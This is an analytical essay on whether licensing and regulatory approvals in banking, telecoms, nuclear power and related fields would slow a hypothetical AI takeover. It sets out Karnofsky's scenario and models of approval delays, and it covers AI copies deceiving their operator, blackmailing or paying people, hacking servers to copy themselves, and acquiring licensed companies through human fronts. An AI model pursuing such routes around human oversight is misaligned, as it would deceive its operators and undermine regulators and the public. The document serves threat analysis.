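# Licences and approvals as a brake on AI takeover: banking, telecoms, biotechnology, aviation and nuclear power

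## Why licences bear on whether a fast AI could take over

A licence is a government's permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Most countries require one to run a bank, broadcast on most radio frequencies, sell a new medicine, fly paying passengers or operate a nuclear reactor. Officials may also call it a charter, permit, certificate, registration or approval, and an applicant may wait from a few days to several years for it.

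An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain enough power to overrule human governments, against the wishes of the people who built them. Many of those who take the possibility seriously expect such systems to work far faster than people do. Licensing matters because some of what an AI would need to take over requires approval from officials, who decide at their own pace. How much requires approval, and how strict the requirement is, varies between fields of law.

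### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs of roughly human ability could take over if there were a great many of them and they worked together. The older account of takeover relied on superintelligence, an AI so far beyond human ability that it could invent decisive weapons or talk people into almost anything. Karnofsky assumes hostile intent and considers only whether the attempt could succeed.

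Training an AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so its developer could run a very large number of copies. Karnofsky supposes that an AI that can do whatever a person can do from a remote computer arrives around 2036, that training it takes about 10^30 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and that running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the computing power that trained the system to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each machine, which might bring their number into the billions.

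Parts of Karnofsky's argument are uncertain. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of his essay from the same year, estimates that 10^30 FLOP would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 rates, a tenth of the world's annual output. It adds that computing costs seem to halve every two and a half to four years, which would still leave a bill of between $150 billion and $750 billion in 2036. *A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios* doubts that more researchers produce faster progress, because the number of academic articles published each year has risen more than a hundredfold in about seventy years with no clear acceleration in science or the economy. That is a fair objection to the idea that a huge population of AIs would quickly invent new weapons, but it is weaker against the rest of Karnofsky's case, in which the copies mostly need to earn, buy and recruit.

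The AIs Karnofsky describes need not be faster than people. A clearer source for the claim about speed is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He pictures millions of copies of a powerful AI, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, a year of desk work would take less than four days.

If AI copies run on somebody else's servers, the owner can switch them off. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could avoid this by setting up an "AI headquarters", property they control where they can run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment without interference. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting the servers and buying the land. They might deceive the company that runs them, so that its machines appear to be doing profitable work while serving as the headquarters.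 If they already operated enough drones and other weapons, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. From there they would make money (for example, by trading in financial markets), develop weapons, set up manufacturing robots and break into computers around the world.

Karnofsky also describes a takeover scenario for a world that has kept human-level AI scarce. In it, a single system hacks into enough servers to copy itself a few times, recruits a few people, and grows behind what looks like an ordinary group renting machines for quantitative finance.

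The law hardly appears in this story, and where it does, the AIs deal with it by acting through people. Karnofsky thinks the authorities would find it very hard to detect the danger and respond, because the headquarters "would officially be human property". That may be right about land and rented servers, but it is less obviously right about activities that the people fronting for the AIs would need a government's permission to start.

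### Steps that wait for the world

Adding workers speeds up a job only if they can work in parallel. A cell culture that needs two weeks to grow will still need two weeks if a hundred million researchers are working on it, and an experiment that builds on its result cannot start before then. Amodei lists this first among the limits on powerful AI and calls it the "speed of the outside world". He separately lists "constraints from humans", such as the legal requirements on clinical trials.

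Before writing the takeover essay, Karnofsky had raised this difficulty in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), a note on the weakest part of an earlier series about explosive technological progress. Karnofsky asked what would happen if AIs could propose experiments and run them, "but not get regulatory clearance for them". The small share of tasks that AIs could not do quickly might then hold back the rest. Karnofsky accepted this but replied that automation need not reach the whole economy. AIs that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough to set off explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power. The note does not cover which of those activities would need government approval.

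The 2022 critique's main objection is that turning ideas into products takes time. Even if hundreds of millions of AIs produced a flood of designs and drug candidates, somebody would still have to build and refine physical prototypes, find components, run trials with customers or patients, secure regulatory approval and sell the result. By the critique's figures, a new medicine has taken around 10 to 15 years to get from idea to market, and energy technologies have taken decades. The first developer of human-level AI might have only six months to two years without a rival that matches it, and competitors would be lobbying to hold it back during that time. The critique therefore doubts that so large a workforce could turn out marketable products in the time available, though it accepts that the developer could raise capital against its inventions to support itself while it waited. It raises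 the same objection to the idea that AIs could earn money and spend it on more AIs, because turning wealth into chips or power plants takes time and leaves people in the process "as threats (to AI) or bottlenecks, or likely both".

The critique argues that AIs could get a safe headquarters more easily than in Karnofsky's scenario. It predicts that the United States and China will treat advanced AI as a military matter and build hardened research sites for it, with their own power supply and protection against missiles. Humans would then have knowingly given the AIs a safe place because of national rivalry, and the AIs would not have needed to trick anybody. This matters for permits because the government that wants such a site also decides who may build one. The critique is presented as a weakly held, non-specialist view, and it still treats an AI takeover as plausible.

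Its argument about delay also covers fewer cases than it first seems to. It takes years before anyone may lawfully sell a new medicine. That delay would hold up an AI that wanted income from medicines, but not one that wanted a weapon, because it would have nothing to sell.

Hendrik Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a computer simulation in which an agent works through a pool of possible steps, many of them dead ends. Each trial takes a fixed time however clever the agent is. Intelligence, written β, is the chance that the agent chooses the best available step instead of picking at random. If a share r of the pool is useful, the chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)r. An agent with β = 0.9 therefore finds useful steps at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, if trial times are equal.

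In a digital setting, where trials are quick, the cleverer agent finished 8.6 times faster. Luuk then added a mandatory wait for authorisation to ten of the hundred real steps, and the advantage fell to 2.8 times. The clever agent wastes almost no time on dead ends, so a fixed wait takes up a larger share of its total time. When each trial took a hundred times as long, to reflect the pace of the physical world, even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time, against 9.4 in the digital setting.

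Luuk acknowledges that these figures illustrate a mechanism and do not predict how long any real agency would delay a real AI. The simulated agent has to wait for authorisations because the design assumes that a run ends only when the agent has collected every gain open to it, including those that need approval. A real agent might be able to do without a step that needs approval, or get the same thing from somebody who already has it. Luuk makes an exception for purely digital routes, such as financial transfers at machine speed, where an agent may act before anyone can mount a defence.

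*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the forecasting literature, describes the same disagreement about AI progress in general. One camp expects bottlenecks to persist however much AI contributes to research, while its critics reply that highly capable systems will find ways around them. Amodei expects the limits to constrain intelligence at first, and expects intelligence to find ways around them later, for instance by helping to create jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. But the legal limits Amodei describes bind an AI that respects the law. Amodei writes that an aligned AI (one whose aims fit those of the people it serves) would not want to break laws, and sets aside the unaligned case, which is the one that matters in a takeover.

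Licensing can be useful even if it only delays an AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records the argument that physical and infrastructural constraints prevent a fast takeover, so society would have time to observe, debate and respond. A licence application can help society observe, because the applicant has to tell an official who it is and what it intends to do. How much this helps depends on how truthful the application is and how closely anyone reads it.

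### What a licence covers

Licensing differs from most criminal law in its timing. The law against fraud lets people trade and punishes the dishonest afterwards. A licensing law bans an activity for everyone except applicants who have first satisfied a named agency. This requirement causes delay, though how much of the delay comes from the applicant, the agency or the physical world varies greatly between fields. The agency usually keeps some control after approval, through inspections and the power to suspend or revoke the licence.

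A licence requirement stands between an actor and something it wants. Approvals cover four kinds of object, and the checks depend on which kind is being approved.

A bank charter covers a company. The agency reviews the owners, managers, capital and business plan, then permits that company to take deposits and lend. A reactor permit covers an activity at a site, where a particular operator may run a particular design. Approval of a medicine covers a product and is based on evidence of what the substance does in patients with a particular condition. A pilot's certificate covers a person who has passed the tests and logged the hours. People who run facilities can also be vetted individually. In the United States, the official responsible for a laboratory that holds select agents (pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories may hold) has to pass a government security check.

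One business may need several of these. An airline needs a company certificate, aircraft of an approved design, and certified pilots.

Approvals differ in whether and how they can be transferred. A buyer can acquire a bank's shares, usually with the regulator's consent, and the bank keeps its charter. A reactor permit can't be used at another site. A pilot can't sell a certificate but can use it in a new job. An AI system would ordinarily have to act through a person or a legal entity such as a company, so it matters from the start who holds the licence.

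### The capabilities and the questions to ask

The licences and approvals that matter here control access to a takeover-relevant capability, meaning a resource or power that would materially help an AI to overpower human institutions. A hairdressing licence does not. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, gives a reason to look at resources before intentions. An agent needs resources to reach its goals, whatever they are, so whoever controls those resources has leverage over what the agent does.

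Six kinds of capability cover most of what Karnofsky's scenario calls for:

- Money rents servers, buys property and pays human allies.
- Computing power sets how many copies of an AI can run, and so how much work they can do.
- Energy runs the computers and the factories. A supply that outsiders cannot cut is part of what would make a headquarters safe.
- Communications connect the copies with one another and with the people and machines they direct. Karnofsky supposes that the AIs might manage much of this with ordinary email accounts.
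- Movement and robots include drones, aircraft, rockets, vehicles and factory machines, through which software acts on physical things.
- Biology means the ability to grow, alter or make dangerous organisms. Karnofsky names biological weapons among those that AIs might develop.

Companies and universities want all of these for ordinary reasons, so governments tend to license the risky parts instead of banning them.

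One question about every licence or approval needed for these capabilities is how long it takes to get, from the decision to apply until the day the applicant may lawfully begin. The answer has to separate work that an AI could do faster from waiting that it could not shorten.

An actor may be able to avoid applying for a licence by buying or borrowing one that somebody else already holds. It could buy one by taking over the licensed company, or borrow one by becoming the company's customer or partner, or by hiring the person named on the certificate. A licensing process that delays a new applicant for three years is a weak obstacle if buying a licensed company takes three months.

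Some capabilities may not require a licence, either because the law exempts the activity or because it never covered it. An actor may also go ahead unlawfully. Apart from physical obstacles, the licence requirement can then stop the actor only if inspectors notice or suppliers of an essential material refuse to deal with a customer who has no licence.

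## Where the time goes in an approval

Luuk's simulation treated each authorisation as a single fixed wait. A real application passes back and forth between the applicant, the agency and sometimes a laboratory or test site. An applicant that works faster shortens only its own share of the total time.

### The stages of an application

The applicant first writes a business plan or a safety analysis, collects records on its owners and managers, and completes the forms. Most of this preparation is reading, calculating and writing, which the applicant can do at its own pace. But a new bank, for example, also has to raise capital and find directors, and it doesn't control how long investors and candidates take to decide.

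When the application arrives, officials check that nothing is missing, at a pace the agency sets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks in the United States, says in its June 2026 bulletin *Filing Decision Process* that it will return a filing that lacks required information "before engaging in any meaningful processing".

Many agencies then publish a notice so that competitors, neighbours and anyone else affected can object. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio spectrum in the United States, has a standard timeline for difficult licence transfers between companies. Objections are due 30 days after the notice, answers to them 15 days later, and replies about a week after that. An applicant that wrote its answer in an hour would still have to wait for the remaining deadlines.

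During the review, officials compare the application with the legal standard and consult other agencies. The pace depends on how many qualified reviewers there are and what other work they have.

Reviewers usually find gaps in an application and send written questions, so the work passes back and forth between the agency and the applicant. In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,236 documents from the advanced-reactor files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and found that 69% were answers to the agency's questions. They put a formal round of questions at 60 to 90 days, during which staff draft the question, managers approve it, the applicant prepares an answer and the agency enters the exchange in the official record.

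Some licences also require a physical demonstration, such as a clinical trial, a test flight or an inspection, and its pace depends on equipment, weather, cells or patients. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) uses optimistic scenarios to set a maximum speed-up of about 100-fold for cognitive research tasks and about 25-fold for physical ones, and reports experts' reasons why real projects might fall short. A trial that has to follow patients for a year cannot be sped up even 25-fold.

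An applicant may still be unable to start after a favourable decision. Agencies often give conditional approval, which takes effect only once the applicant has met requirements such as paying in capital, hiring staff, installing systems and passing a final inspection. This last stage can take longer than the review, and its pace depends largely on employees, suppliers and inspectors. A lawyer quoted in *Applicants Race To Secure National Bank Charters* (Stewart, 2026) estimates that an applicant for a US bank charter takes six to eight months to reach conditional approval, then about a year to complete this last stage.

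### A formula for the total

A simple formula adds up the stages:

T = P/s + R + n(Q + A/s) + D + C

T is the total time. P is the time a human team would need for preparation, and R is the time for the agency's review, including the completeness check and any public notice. In each of the n rounds of questions, the agency takes Q and a human team would take A to answer. D is the time for the physical demonstration, and C is the time needed to meet the opening conditions. The speed-up factor s is how many times faster than a human team an AI does the applicant's share of the work, so it divides only P and A.

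In a hypothetical application, P = 180 days, R = 120, n = 2, Q = 20, A = 30, D = 0 and C = 120.

| Speed-up factor (s) | Total time in days | Gain over a human team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (human team) | 520 | none |
| 2 | 400 | 1.3-fold |
| 10 | 304 | 1.7-fold |
| 100 | about 282 | 1.8-fold |
| Unlimited | 280 | 1.9-fold |

An AI that works ten times as fast as people already saves nine-tenths of the time that greater speed could save. Going from 10 to 100 times human speed would save another 22 days, and any further increase would save less than three more.

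This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 to show how little a computer gains from speeding up only part of a job. If a share f of the total time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. However large s is, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). In the example, the applicant's work takes up 240 of the 520 days, so f is about 0.46 and the limit is about 1.9. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives a less favourable case, in which drafting takes a fifth of the time and AI does it 20 times faster. The whole process then becomes 1.235 times faster, and the limit is 1.25. According to the paper, real work also rarely runs in strict sequence. A faster draft saves no time if the slower one would have been ready before the next mandatory review slot anyway.

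In the formula, P/s overstates the AI's speed because some preparation depends on other people. The formula also treats C as fixed, which understates the AI's speed, since some of the work of meeting opening conditions is writing manuals and setting up software. If half of C in the example were such work, the floor would fall from 280 days to 220.

An application good enough to raise no questions would remove both rounds and bring the unlimited-speed total down to 240 days. That would save more time than increasing an AI's speed from 10 times human speed to unlimited speed.

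Using a model calibrated on past reviews, Dave and colleagues at two US national laboratories projected how much AI might shorten a reactor design review that takes 42 months by conventional methods. The review would take 21 months if the applicant and the regulator both used AI to draft documents but still exchanged them through the formal process. It would take 15 months if their AI agents could also put routine questions to each other through a shared, recorded channel, which the team proposes. In a mock review, two rounds of technical questions took under two minutes, but the team had built the agents on both sides. Both projections assume that the regulator uses AI too, which an applicant cannot bring about by working faster. The proposal would also still require a named person to sign every binding decision.

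### How quickly AI can write an application

The clearest measurement of the P/s term comes from a test that the Department of Energy (2026) ran with several partners. An AI tool turned an existing safety analysis into 208 pages of a reactor licence application in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. In calendar days, that is a speed-up factor of roughly 30 to 40.

However, the test covered only one chapter, and the tool worked from safety documents that experts had already written. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an expert who checked the result compared it to a "Revision 0" document, or first draft. Gaps in the source documents carried over into the output, and the tool had some trouble telling a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges. The speed-up for a whole preparation stage would therefore be less than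 30-fold, though in the invented example even a tenfold speed-up would give most of the benefit.

The only evidence from banking is Stewart's report that a lawyer and a consultant suspect some firms of using AI to write charter applications. The lawyer read the OCC's bulletin as a complaint about "slop". The consultant, Michele Alt, said that some applications look good until an experienced regulator examines the details, and that AI cannot do the critical analysis behind them. This may describe hurried applicants well, but it is weaker evidence about what a capable system could produce if its operator gave it time and accurate information.

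### What a large number of AIs adds

Karnofsky's takeover scenario depends more on the number of AI copies than on their speed, but Amdahl's law also limits how much extra copies help. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) finds this limit in teams of AI agents. The paper also gives the usual counterargument, Gustafson's law, which says that extra workers can take on more tasks in the same time even when they can't finish a given task sooner. In the case of licences, extra copies could apply for many at once.

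Suppose a project needs three licences that take 280, 200 and 90 days. Obtaining them one after another takes 570 days, but applying for them in parallel takes 280, because the project waits only for the slowest. Similarly, when an applicant bundles several requests, the NRC gives the bundle the longest of the individual schedules. A well-staffed company can also apply in parallel, so the advantage of AI copies here is mostly that they make staff cheaper. Applying in parallel doesn't help when one approval is a precondition for the next.

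Agencies can also run their own steps in parallel. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes savings of up to eight months in reviews of reactor construction permits to parallel reviews, better management and work with the NRC's safety advisory committee. R can therefore be shortened, but it is the agency that can do so.

Copies could also file several applications for the same kind of licence, hoping that one succeeds. If each application has a chance p of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of k applications succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3, filing five applications instead of one would raise the chance from 30% to 83%.

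But refusals are seldom independent, because the same officials apply the same policy and applications from one source tend to share weaknesses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agency will refuse every applicant of this kind, and otherwise each application has a 60% chance of approval. A single application still has a 30% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of five succeeds is only about 49.5%, and no number of applications can raise it above 50%. The OCC allows applicants to try again after a refusal, so they can correct their mistakes. But each new attempt has to go through the agency's stages again, which in the invented example takes at least 160 days before a decision, however fast the AI works.

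Agencies may also respond to repeated filing by limiting it. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, found that AI tools had enabled some scientists to submit more than 40 applications in one round. The NIH (2025) then capped applications at six a year for each lead researcher, and said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. The cap applies to grants rather than licences, but it shows how easily an agency can remove the advantage of filing in bulk.

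### Queues and how agencies defend themselves

How long an agency takes to decide an application depends partly on how many others it receives. In the simplest model of a queue, applications arrive at random at an average rate of λ a month, and one office can decide an average of μ a month. The mean time from filing to decision is then 1/(μ − λ) months. If the office can decide 10 applications a month and receives 8, the mean time is half a month. If it receives 9.5, the mean time is two months, so 19% more applications make the wait four times as long. If it receives 10 or more a month, the backlog grows without limit.

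Longer applications have a similar effect because an office can decide fewer of them. With 8 applications arriving a month, a fall in capacity from 10 decisions a month to 8.5 also raises the wait to two months. An AI that sent one agency a large batch of applications would lengthen its own R.

The length of a queue depends on how much cases vary in the time they take, as well as on how many there are. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks work drafted by AI, where reviewers miss some errors, which return later as repair work. The average task can take less human time while the queue gets longer, because a few very slow cases hold up everything behind them. The model also implies that overloaded reviewers will rationally check less and let through drafts they would have examined in a quieter month.

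Something similar happened at a software company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that the share of accepted code changes that got a substantive human review fell from about 48% to about 21%. Overall delays eased only because more changes skipped that review. Among those that still received it, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours, up from about 63 before the push. A licensing agency usually has less freedom to approve work with little scrutiny, but the case suggests that a surge in applications could make approval easier to get as well as slower.

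Government offices are already seeing more and longer submissions. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources had linked to AI. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts blamed AI-generated claims for much of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In most cases, people used AI to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves.

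Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their collection does not prove that AI caused the surges. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out. The collection consists largely of court claims, complaints, benefit applications and public comments, so it is indirect evidence about licensing. Applicants for a bank charter or a reactor permit need capital and a real project as well as a document, which should keep the number of applications lower.

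An agency can defend itself against weak applications by returning them after a short check, which takes little of the reviewers' time and loses the applicant its place in the queue. The OCC may also return an application later if the answers to its questions are inadequate, and it plans to publish its refusals. Simpson Thacher's *OCC Signals Heightened Focus on De Novo Charter Application Quality* (2026), a law firm's reading of the bulletin, concludes that applicants should not count on fixing basic problems after they file. Early returns work against hasty applicants, whether human or AI. An AI that filed one careful application might benefit, because the agency would have removed weaker ones from the queue.

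Schmitz and colleagues list other defences, including fees, limits on the number of submissions, identity checks and in-person appointments. They judge that these would stop most floods, and governments had already added such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases. A fee would not deter a well-funded AI, but an appointment would require it to find a person to attend. Agencies are adopting AI as well. Jones (2026) reports in *FCA programme reveals 1% rise in fees and new AI authorisation tool* that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is building an AI tool to speed up its authorisations.

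### What a review clock leaves out

Many agencies publish a deadline or target for deciding applications, but it rarely covers the whole wait. The FCC aims to decide difficult transfers within 180 days, but the count starts only when it publishes a notice accepting the application. By then the applicant has already prepared the filing, met with staff and corrected anything incomplete. The target is also informal, so the applicant has no right to a decision by day 180, although routine cases finish well before then.

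The FCC can also pause the count, which it may do when an applicant misses the deadline for answering a question or substantially changes its application, or when law-enforcement or national-security agencies have not finished their own checks. This is known as a clock stop. Occasionally the FCC sets the clock back to an earlier date. It says that a stop does not itself delay the decision and only records that something else might. That is fair, but the wait is still longer than the number of days counted. A fast AI could avoid stops caused by late answers, but it could not speed up a security check.

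Official timelines also end at different stages. The NRC's published schedules run from the end of its acceptance review to its final safety evaluation, which comes before the licensing decision. A presidential order of May 2025 told the agency to set deadlines running from the "first required step" to the final decision, but the NRC has left that change to a future rule.

In Britain, the FCA aims to decide on new insurance firms within four months if the application is complete and ten if it is not. A complete application could therefore save up to six months, but the FCA does not always meet these targets. Insurance Age's *FCA insurance authorisation service declines in final quarter* reports that the regulator met them in 82.1% of cases from January to March 2026, against a goal of 95%.

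In the invented example, an agency that stopped its clock while the applicant answered its questions could truthfully report a 120-day review, even though the human team would have waited 520 days to open for business and the fastest possible AI would have waited 280.

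## Bank charters and access to payment systems

The OCC publishes charter applications and its decisions on them, so banking offers real dates to set beside the invented example.

A bank charter permits a company to take deposits from the public and lend the money out. Customers can withdraw their deposits, but the bank can use the money until they do, so its owners control much more money than they put in. Regulators limit how much more by setting a minimum leverage ratio, which is the bank's core capital divided by its total assets. A bank that has to keep this ratio at 12% or higher can hold up to about $8.30 of loans and other assets for every dollar of capital.

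A charter also makes a bank eligible for a master account, which is an account at one of the Federal Reserve Banks. Banks settle what they owe one another by moving balances between these accounts. A company without a master account has to send its payments through a bank that has one, and that bank can charge for, delay or refuse them.

### Charters, licences and ordinary accounts

A national trust bank looks after other people's assets. According to the OCC, it usually acts for clients in a position of trust and provides custody and safekeeping. Trust banks typically do not lend from customers' deposits, and one recent applicant to the OCC planned to keep its customers' dollars in accounts at other banks. The OCC supervised about 60 national trust banks at the end of 2025 (OCC, 2025).

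A money-transmitter licence from a US state lets a company move customers' money. Wise, a British payments company, holds such licences in 48 states. It has no US bank charter, so it reaches the payment system through accounts at chartered banks.

An ordinary customer needs no licence at all. The bank decides whether to open the account, after checking who the customer is.

| Form of access | Take deposits and lend them? | Own account at the Federal Reserve? | Who decides |
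|---|---|---|---|
| Full national bank charter | Yes | If a Reserve Bank agrees | OCC, deposit insurer and Federal Reserve |
| National trust charter | Generally no | Paused in May 2026 for uninsured trust banks | OCC, and a Reserve Bank for the account |
| Money-transmitter licence | No | No | Each state |
| Customer account | No | No | The bank |

### The route for a new bank

The OCC's review comes first. A group of at least five people files a business plan, financial projections, draft policies, and background reports and fingerprints for the proposed directors and senior managers. The public has 30 days to comment. Officials then consider whether the organisers know banking law, whether the managers have relevant experience, and whether the bank has enough capital and can expect to make a profit and operate safely. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, wants decisions within 120 days of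 filing. American Banker's *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026* (2026), a list of applications up to April, found that the agency had met this target for most of the charters requested in the previous six months.

A full-service bank also needs insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors if a bank fails. On 10 August 2026 the FDIC split its review into two phases. An applicant with a complete filing can expect a contingent authorisation within 120 days, with a list of everything it must do before opening. Final approval follows within the next 12 months, once the applicant has done everything on the list.

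Chorazak, Freas and colleagues warn in *Bank Charter Update*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, that the shorter timetable means applicants must do more of the work before filing. The FDIC expects credible projections, a full account of how the bank will operate and a qualified management team on the first day, and it wants the OCC to receive the same material at the same time. In the formula, this reduces the number of question rounds (n) and increases preparation (P). An AI would gain from the change, except in the part of preparation spent recruiting experienced bankers.

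A national bank must also join the Federal Reserve System by buying stock in its regional Reserve Bank, but membership does not guarantee a Federal Reserve master account. Custodia, a bank for digital-asset businesses, sued over its request for one, and an appeals court ruled that Reserve Banks may reject legally eligible firms. The Supreme Court has declined to review that ruling, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026).

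The Federal Reserve's policy on accounts is also unsettled, so applicants have neither a deadline nor settled criteria to plan around. In May 2026 the Fed proposed new rules on access and stopped opening accounts for uninsured trust banks in the meantime (Payment Expert, 2026). The proposal includes a limited "skinny" account for payments, and more than two dozen community banks wrote to object (Volkova, 2026, *Community banks push back on Fed's 'skinny' account proposal*). A separate 120-day review of which firms should have access to the Fed's payment services ended in September, but PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026) found no public conclusions.

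### How long the approved banks took

The best-documented case is Erebor Bank, which Palmer Luckey, Peter Thiel and other technology investors set up to serve technology companies. It applied for a charter on 11 June 2025 (Erebor Bank, 2025), and the OCC gave conditional approval 126 days later, on 15 October. The organisers had planned to apply for deposit insurance only after that decision, and the FDIC approved it in mid-December. Erebor received its final charter in February 2026, about eight months after it applied.

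The conditional approval came with a long list of things to finish. In its letter to Erebor's lawyers, the OCC (2025) required the bank to:

- hire an outside auditor;
- adopt written policies against money laundering and bad lending;
- obtain the agency's consent to every new director and senior executive;
- submit a full description of its computer systems, including the core banking software that Erebor was building for itself;
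- give at least 60 days' notice of its opening date, confirm that everything was ready, and request an inspection.

The approval would lapse if Erebor did not raise its capital within 12 months or open within 18.

Under these terms, a very fast applicant could open roughly 180 days after filing at the earliest. This assumes that it files with the OCC and the FDIC on the same day, that both agencies decide on day 120, and that it has already hired its staff, raised its capital and built its systems. It would still have to give the OCC 60 days' notice after that. Erebor needed at least 235 days, so unlimited speed after filing would have saved it two or three months at most, and part of that saving would come from applying to the two agencies in parallel.

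Other new banks have taken longer to get from conditional to final approval. The OCC conditionally approved a trust bank for Circle, the company behind the dollar-backed token USDC, in December 2025. Final approval came on 10 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC's Recent Charter Approvals Signal Momentum for Digital-Asset Bank Charters* (2026). Circle waited almost seven months, although it was an established company that already had money, staff and working software.

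VALT, a planned digital bank for small businesses in Idaho, got conditional approval 120 days after filing in November 2025. American Banker's *De novo VALT bank gets swift charter approval* reports that the bank still had to obtain deposit insurance and Federal Reserve membership, complete audits and set up controls against money laundering. The terms included $25 million of initial capital, and VALT's founder said they were what the company had expected. OpenReserve, another recent applicant, must raise $210 million. Forkast reports that it has until September 2027 to do so and aims to open by March 2028.

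The lawyer quoted by Stewart allowed six to eight months to reach conditional approval and about a year after that to open. Recent applicants have therefore completed the first stage faster than the lawyer estimated. Erebor and Circle also completed the second stage faster than estimated, but the banks that have already opened are bound to be the quick ones, and those still working through their conditions will raise the average.

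### Why the OCC turned applicants away

In July 2026 the OCC denied Wise's application for a trust charter, the agency's first charter denial under the current administration. Wise had applied in June 2025, so the decision took about 13 months, more than three times the 120-day target.

Less than a month after Wise filed, state regulators announced a $4.2 million settlement with its US business over weak controls against money laundering. They had found late reports of suspicious activity, unreliable data for monitoring transactions and earlier faults that the company had not corrected in time. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1381* (2026) reasoned that the new bank would rely on the same compliance programme and would face stricter rules than those Wise US had already broken. It also found that the proposed managers and directors had too little experience of trust business.

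Wise had made its application conditional on getting a Federal Reserve account, and it said the pause on accounts for uninsured trust banks had made the application unworkable as filed.

Bunq, a Dutch online bank, applied for a full charter in January 2026, and the OCC refused it on 4 August. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1384* (2026) first discusses the source of the starting capital. Bunq's application said that $50 million would come from the founder's personal holdings, but later information suggested that it would come from a dividend paid by the Dutch bank. Bunq then raised the figure to $58.3 million without explaining where the extra money would come from. Officials asked about this several times, in writing and in interviews, and never got a clear answer.

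Bunq's main loan product was to be an unsecured credit card, but nobody on its proposed board or management team had experience with that product. The proposed chief executive planned to work part-time and spend most of the year outside the United States. The OCC also thought that Bunq's forecasts of loan losses were too low compared with similar banks, and that its marketing plan was unrealistic for a company few Americans had heard of.

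A capable AI could have fixed some of these problems by keeping the capital figures consistent, building loss forecasts from American data and budgeting properly for marketing. Better drafting could not have overcome Wise's settlement or the lack of credit card experience among Bunq's directors. Interviews would also be difficult, because the people who will run the bank have to answer for themselves. Seay (2026) read the two denials as a message from the OCC that a strong management team is important, a requirement discussed in *The people a licence must name*.

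Zerohash, which provides digital-asset services to other financial companies, applied for a trust charter in early March 2026. The OCC returned the application without a decision on 17 July, as Lucy reported in *Zerohash charter application returned in first for OCC* (2026). The OCC had issued its bulletin on incomplete filings a month earlier. By 1 September Zerohash had filed again, according to Lucy's *Zerohash refiles its trust bank charter application to OCC* (2026). Even if the OCC decides on the second application in exactly the 120 days it targets, Zerohash will have waited about ten months for a conditional answer.

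Euro-area law is stricter about such delays. Under the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive, authorities must give notice of a refusal within six months of receiving a complete application, and must in any case decide within 12 months of the original filing. The American period of 120 days is shorter, but it is a target for complete filings. The European limit would have required a decision on Wise at least a month earlier, though nothing suggests the decision would have been different.

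### Politics and the pace of approval

Erebor was the first new bank in four years to receive a full charter from the OCC. In the first quarter of 2026, nearly 20 financial technology companies applied for OCC charters or received conditional approval. Chorazak and colleagues, whose firm filed Erebor's application, say the agencies are now approving applications at a record pace.

A swing of that size reflects a change in the attitude of the people in charge, not in the paperwork. Erebor's lawyers completed a standard application form, and the OCC still judges applicants on management, capital and prospects. But Gould took office wanting more new banks and said so publicly. American Banker's list cites research by the data company PitchBook, which found that companies had applied because they saw a "now-or-never moment" under the current administration.

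Two other explanations deserve some weight. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, set federal rules for stablecoins (digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem for a fixed sum, usually a dollar) and gave digital-asset companies a new reason to want trust charters. Low interest rates had also made new banks less profitable for much of the previous 15 years, so few people applied for charters. The fall in the number of American banks, from 9,943 in 1995 to 4,036 in 2023, is even weaker evidence, because mergers account for much of it. Even so, politics appears to have made the largest difference in the last two years. The review stage lasts about four months under one set of officials, while most potential applicants may not think it worth starting under another.

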